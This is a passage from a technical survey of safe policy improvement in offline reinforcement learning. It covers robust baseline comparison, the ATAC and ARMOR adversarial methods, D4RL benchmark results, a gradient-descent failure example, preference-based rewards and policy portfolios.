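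One reason for setting the baseline's errors to zero was that the data often come from the baseline, so its transitions are well estimated. In this test, however, the random behavior policy took the baseline's action only a quarter of the time, and the estimates for that action were no better than the others. Since good data on the baseline can't explain RBC's safety here, a likelier reason is that the algorithm penalizes every action except the baseline's, so it seldom departs from the baseline without strong evidence.

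The size of the errors is also puzzling. Spreading 3,000 samples over 144 state-action pairs gives about 21 per pair, so the sampling bound at $\delta=0.05$ is about 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. The paper doesn't give its $\delta$, but the choice hardly matters, since even $\delta=1$ gives 1.7. With a bound of 1.8, nature can move about 90% of the probability to the least valuable next state. RBC would then leave the baseline only where the baseline's prospects were almost that bad, so its improvement should be close to zero across the graph.

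The reported gains don't fit this. The axis may count samples per pair, which would make the bound at 3,000 about 0.15, or the experiment may have used a tighter error function. But the paper describes the axis as the number of transition samples and refers to the sampling bound, which supports neither explanation. So the graph shows that RBC can do well at some level of model error, but it isn't clear what that level is.

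Petrik and colleagues also didn't compute the optimum of their own objective or the worst-case improvement of the policies that RBC produced. The experiment compares RBC with simpler methods, but without those two values we can't tell how far RBC's policies fall short of the optimum.

### Battery trading

In the second problem, an operator buys and sells electricity using a battery that wears out with use. A state consists of the charge, the remaining capacity and one of 10 price levels. The reward is the money from the trade minus the cost of wear. The discount factor is 0.9999, so rewards in the distant future still matter.

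Only the price movements are uncertain, so there are 10 unknown distributions, one for each current price, rather than one for each of the 1,000 state-action pairs that Petrik and colleagues count. This greatly reduces the data needed. If we apply the sampling bound to the price process alone, 1,000 observations spread evenly over the prices give an error of about 0.49, and 5,500 give about 0.21.

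Petrik and colleagues report in the July 2016 version that low prices appeared in the observations more often than high ones, so the errors were larger at high prices. They also explain there that the baseline comes from solving a simplified problem with the 10 price levels merged into 3. This baseline is a plausible stand-in for a rule a firm might already use.

The graph covers 1,000 to 5,500 samples and averages only 5 runs. RBC was best in most cases. Solving the robust MDP without a baseline (ROB) did about as well as solving the estimated model (EXP). The vertical axis runs from −0.20 to 0.15 and is labeled as a percentage. If that label is correct, every difference is a fraction of one percent. If the values are fractions instead, the axis runs from −20% to 15%.

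This problem also reveals a weakness in the algorithm that doesn't show up in the grid. Each current price has one unknown distribution, whatever the operator does. But as written, the algorithm treats that distribution as known when the operator follows the baseline and as uncertain otherwise.

Suppose the battery holds 9 units and can discharge one per period. After the next price change, each stored unit will be worth 4 or 8, with equal estimated probability and an L1 error bound of 0.6. The baseline holds all 9 units, and the alternative is to sell one now for 7.5. Ignoring discounting, the expected value of a stored unit is between 4.8 and 7.2, so selling gains at least 0.3 in every model. But the algorithm values holding at $9\times6=54$ and selling at $7.5+8\times4.8=45.9$, so it keeps the baseline. Uncertainty about the 8 units kept in either case should cancel, but the algorithm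 counts it only against selling. The separate test is too cautious in the same way.

### A critic that looks for cases where the baseline wins

A robot's state may consist of a dozen or more joint angles and speeds, so no table can list all the combinations. Methods for such problems use a critic, a neural network $f(x,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following a given policy afterwards. Learning a policy from logged data alone is called offline reinforcement learning.

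Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought the comparison with a baseline into this setting. Their method, ATAC, uses the behavior policy as the baseline. For a policy $\pi$ and a critic $f$, they define

$$\mathcal L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\bigl[f(x,\pi)-f(x,a)\bigr],$$

where $f(x,\pi)$ is the critic's average value for the actions $\pi$ would take in state $x$, and $a$ is the action in the logs. If $f$ is the true value function of $\pi$, this quantity equals $1-\gamma$ times the return of $\pi$ minus that of the behavior policy.

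The critic is adversarial. It minimizes

$$\mathcal L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f),$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the average squared Bellman error, the difference between $f(x,a)$ and the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. So the critic looks for values that make $\pi$ look worse than the behavior policy, at a price for contradicting the data. The number $\beta\ge0$ sets that price. The policy then maximizes $\mathcal L(\pi,f^\pi)$, where $f^\pi$ is the critic's answer to $\pi$.

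A small example shows the effect of $\beta$. A policy chooses once between two actions, which pay 2 and 5. The behavior policy takes the better one 10% of the time, and the critic's values must be between 0 and 10. With $\beta=0$ the critic's values need not fit the rewards and can make any departure from the behavior policy look bad, so the best policy is the behavior policy itself. With $\beta=1$ the best policy takes the better action 37% of the time, and from $\beta=10/3$ upwards it always does.

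In this example no value of $\beta$ gives a policy worse than the behavior policy, and Cheng and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The true value function of $\pi$ has no Bellman error and is always available to the critic, so the minimum of the critic's objective is at most the true advantage of $\pi$ (times $1-\gamma$). Since $\mathcal E$ is never negative, $\mathcal L(\pi,f^\pi)$ is also at most this value. For the behavior policy itself, $\mathcal L$ is zero for every critic. The policy with the highest $\mathcal L(\pi,f^\pi)$ therefore scores at least zero, so its true advantage is also at least zero.

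This is the 2016 safety argument with critics in place of models, and it has similar conditions. The critic network must be able to represent the true value function of every policy considered, and the policy network must be able to represent the behavior policy. The proof also uses exact averages over the data distribution, whereas a finite dataset adds estimation error.

A critic that only minimizes the policy's own value gives no such protection. At $\beta=0$ it can assign zero to everything, which makes all policies tie. In one test, Cheng and colleagues found that ATAC beat the behavior policy for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while a method based on worst-case return did so only in a narrow range. The wider range matters because there is no reliable way to choose such a setting from logged data alone.

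### Models that fit nearly as well as the best one

ATAC averages over states and actions in the logs, so it can compare a policy only with the one that produced those logs. Comparing with another baseline requires a model to predict which states that baseline would reach. ARMOR (Xie and colleagues; Bhardwaj and colleagues), the source of the fixed-point lemma, therefore returns to the 2016 objective but uses a different uncertainty set.

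In place of an error bound for each state-action pair, ARMOR uses a measure of how badly a model $M$ fits the whole dataset:

$$\ell(M)=\sum_{\text{data}}\left[-\log P_M(x'|x,a)+\frac{(R_M(x,a)-r)^2}{V_{\max}^2}\right].$$

The first term is large if the model gives a low probability to a transition that occurred, and the second is large if the model predicts the reward $r$ poorly. As before, $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of the returns. The uncertainty set contains every model in some class $\mathcal M$ whose misfit is within $\alpha$ of the smallest.

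Suppose a transition led to a good state in 60 of 100 observations, rewards are known, and the class consists of 99 models with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. Setting $\alpha=\log(99/0.05)$, about 7.6, is enough for 95% confidence. The set then contains the models from 0.41 to 0.77.

When there are several transitions, they share a single allowance $\alpha$. A model that departs from the data at one transition has less room to depart at another, so the uncertainty is coupled across transitions. A neural network couples it further because each parameter affects predictions in many states. Where there are no data, only the model class limits what nature can choose.

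Bhardwaj and colleagues prove an improvement theorem: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy that solves this max-min problem returns at least as much as the baseline. The theorem assumes that the true model is in $\mathcal M$, that the policy class includes the baseline, and that $\alpha\ge c\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$ for some constant $c$. The baseline need not have generated the data. The theorem also requires no minimum amount of data, because with little data the set is large and the policy stays close to the baseline.

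Any larger $\alpha$ also works, since enlarging the set can't exclude the true model, but a larger set leaves less room for improvement. A second theorem shows that with $\alpha$ at the threshold, the shortfall from any other policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of logged transitions. The factor multiplying $1/\sqrt n$ is small only if the data cover both that policy and the baseline well.

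For neural networks the threshold is very large. A network with half a million 32-bit parameters belongs to a class with $\log|\mathcal M|$ of about 11 million. With a million transitions and $c=1$, the set can include a model under which every observed transition is about 65,000 times less likely than under the best-fitting model. Hardly any improvement over the baseline could be guaranteed for every model in such a set, so in practice the set has to be much smaller than the theorem requires.

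### How ARMOR trains its adversary

An exact search over all policies and all networks is infeasible, so Bhardwaj and colleagues use gradient descent. They replace the limit $\alpha$ with a penalty on misfit, weighted by $\lambda$, and add critics like those in ATAC. Training then alternates between the policy and an adversary made up of the model and two critics.

The adversary takes a step that reduces the critics' value for the policy's actions relative to the baseline's actions, the critics' inconsistency with the model, and the model's misfit to the real data. Lowering the policy's relative value changes the model only indirectly, because the critics have to agree with the model's predictions. The policy then takes a step to raise its value relative to the baseline.

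The adversary's learning rate is 1,000 times the policy's, so that the adversary can adapt before the policy has changed much. Both policies also run inside the model, starting from real states, and the states they reach become additional training examples. This trains the adversary on situations that the baseline would encounter but the logs don't contain.

If $\lambda=0$, the model does not have to fit the data, and the safest choice for the policy is to imitate the baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues confirmed this on three datasets from expert policies, where the learned policy scored within one point of direct imitation.

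### Benchmark results

The tests use D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. In one series of tests, the baseline is a policy trained to imitate the data, which makes ARMOR an ordinary offline method. The table gives some of the scores reported in 2023 and averages calculated from them. RAMBO also trains an adversarial model, but it maximizes worst-case return without a baseline.

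| Data | ARMOR | ATAC | RAMBO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 101.4 | 85.6 | 92.8 | 29.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium quality | 54.2 | 53.3 | 77.6 | 36.1 |
| Average of nine locomotion datasets | 87.6 | 88.0 | 83.7 | 31.9 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human data | 72.8 | 53.1 | – | 34.4 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, expert data | 112.2 | 136.2 | – | 85.1 |
| Robot hand opening a door, human data | 6.3 | 2.5 | – | 0.5 |

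ARMOR and ATAC score about the same on the locomotion tasks. ARMOR's scores are averages over four runs, and the other methods' scores come from their own papers. The scores measure average performance in the true environment, not the quality of any method's worst-case guarantee.

Most of ARMOR's benchmark performance doesn't depend on finding a bad model. One variant keeps the adversarial critics but trains its model only to fit the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this variant has no guarantee and could do arbitrarily badly, yet it averages 84.7 on the nine locomotion datasets, only three points below the full method. It was less stable on some of the more diverse data. On one Hopper dataset it scored 82.7 with a standard deviation of 23.1, against 97.1 and 4.8 for ARMOR.

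The other series tests improvement over a baseline that the data don't cover. The baseline imitates an expert, while the data come from weaker policies or, for the robot hand, from a few human demonstrations and imitations of them. On 12 of the 14 datasets, this baseline is better than the policy ARMOR learns without it. Over a range of $\beta$, ARMOR is no worse than the baseline on all 14 datasets and clearly better on 5.

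"No worse" here means that the confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient test with few runs, since noisy results overlap easily. The policy's design also helps. In this series the network outputs a correction that is added to the baseline's action, so learning begins near the baseline and moves away slowly. When Bhardwaj and colleagues instead started from a network trained to copy the baseline on the logged states, the result was sometimes far worse than the baseline. The theorem concerns the exact solution, so it doesn't depend on the starting point. The fact that the results do depend on it suggests that training doesn't always get near that solution.

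Tests with poor baselines show how much the choice of baseline affects the result. On mixed-quality Hopper data, ARMOR scored 97.1 when the baseline imitated the data. With a baseline that acted at random and scored 1.2, its results ranged from 1.3 to 57.6 as $\beta$ varied from 0.01 to 1,000. With a baseline that switched randomly between extreme actions and scored 1.3, its results ranged from 33.9 to 79.5. All of these results satisfy the guarantee, which is easy to meet when the baseline is this bad.

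### When the adversary misses the worst model

The improvement theorem applies to the policy that solves the max-min problem, which gradient training may not find. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the adversary is too weak.

How far the chosen policy can fall below the baseline depends on the adversary's error. Suppose the adversary always finds a model in which a policy's improvement over the baseline is within $\varepsilon$ of its true minimum. The policy that looks best against this adversary has an apparent improvement of at least zero, because the baseline is one of the candidates. Its real worst-case improvement is therefore at least $-\varepsilon$. A small $\varepsilon$ would be acceptable, but gradient descent doesn't guarantee a bound on $\varepsilon$.

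It can fail even on a simple problem. Suppose the baseline stays out of a corridor and gets 0, and a new policy enters it and gets 1. A first door then opens with unknown probability $x$, which pays another 0.1. Behind it a second door opens with unknown probability $y$ and leads to a loss of 10. The improvement is

$$1+0.1x-10xy.$$

If the adversary starts at $x=y=0$, raising $x$ alone helps the new policy, and raising $y$ alone changes nothing because no one reaches the second door. Gradient descent therefore stays at $x=y=0$ and returns an improvement of 1. The true worst case is $x=y=1$, where the new policy loses 8.9.

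Dynamic programming would find this model quickly by working backwards from the loss, so the example isn't hard in the sense of complexity theory. But the hardness results imply that, if P ≠ NP, every efficient adversary misses the worst model on some inputs. It is unknown whether robot benchmarks contain anything like the constructions in those proofs.

A tester could still look for failures after training by fixing the learned policy and the baseline, then running many adversaries against them from different starting models. Finding a model on which the policy does worse than the baseline would show that the policy is not guaranteed to do at least as well across the set. Finding none would be weaker evidence, for the reason just given.

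### Rewards known only through comparisons

ARMOR's models include the reward function, and sometimes the reward is the only unknown. When developers tune a language model on human preferences, people compare two answers to the same prompt. A common statistical model says that they prefer answer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Only the difference between the two rewards enters this formula. If people prefer $y$ in 75% of comparisons, the estimated difference is $\log 3$, about 1.1. Rewards of 1.1 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as rewards of −998.9 and −1,000. The worst-case return of a policy is therefore meaningless here, unless one imposes an arbitrary lower limit on rewards. Subtracting the baseline's expected reward on the same prompt removes the unknown constant:

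$$\max_\pi\min_{r}\ \mathbb E\bigl[r(y_\pi)-r(y_B)\bigr],$$

where $y_\pi$ and $y_B$ are answers from the new policy and the baseline, and the minimum runs over the reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best.

This version of the objective avoids the hardness of the original if the prompts and answers can be listed in a table. The expected difference is linear in the rewards, and the set of rewards that fit nearly as well as the best is convex, so standard methods find the worst reward function efficiently. The NP-hardness proofs rely on unknown transition probabilities, which multiply along a path. If the reward model is a neural network, the corresponding set of parameters is no longer convex, and finding the worst one again relies on gradient search.

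### Several policies instead of one

In 2026, Engelen and colleagues also tested their portfolios, which are small sets of precomputed policies that an operator chooses from during use. They measured regret against the best policy for each model, not against a baseline.

In one test, a drone flies through a three-dimensional grid to a goal. The unknowns are wind strength and the chance that a command fails. The largest version has 1,813 states. Another test is the climate control of a data centre, with 330 states, where the unknowns are cooling effectiveness and ambient pressure. Each pair of unknowns affects transitions in many states, so the uncertainty is coupled.

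To build a portfolio, Engelen and colleagues divide the range of each unknown into 10 parts, which gives 100 cells, and compute the best policy for the middle of each cell. They then estimate the regret of every policy in every cell, which gives each policy a list of 100 numbers. A clustering algorithm groups policies with similar lists, and the portfolio contains one representative of each group. For the largest drone problem, the whole computation took about 39 minutes on a laptop.

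| Policies in the portfolio | Regret, largest drone problem | Regret, data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 2.82 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

The second policy brings most of the benefit in both problems, though there was little to gain in absolute terms. In the drone problem, where returns can be as high as 100, even a single policy loses at most about 0.13% of that in the tested environments. In the data centre problem, where returns are bounded by 2,080, the loss falls from about 0.7% to 0.2% of that bound.

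Each figure is the largest regret in 1,000 randomly sampled environments, averaged over three repetitions, so the true worst case can be higher. For example, if the worst environments make up a thousandth of the range, a sample of 1,000 misses them all about 37% of the time.

The figures also assume that the operator always uses the best policy in the portfolio. To find it, Engelen and colleagues run the policies repeatedly in the same unknown environment, favouring those that have done well or that they have tried too few times to judge. With ten policies for the data centre, this procedure identified the best one in only about half of the runs after 10,000 trials, though the policy it recommended by then was nearly as good as the best.

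Trying out a portfolio is risky for an organisation that wants to do no worse than its baseline, even if the portfolio includes the baseline. Including it ensures that the best member is at least as good as the baseline in every model. But the operator has to try the other members to find out whether they are better, and some of those trials may do worse than the baseline would have.
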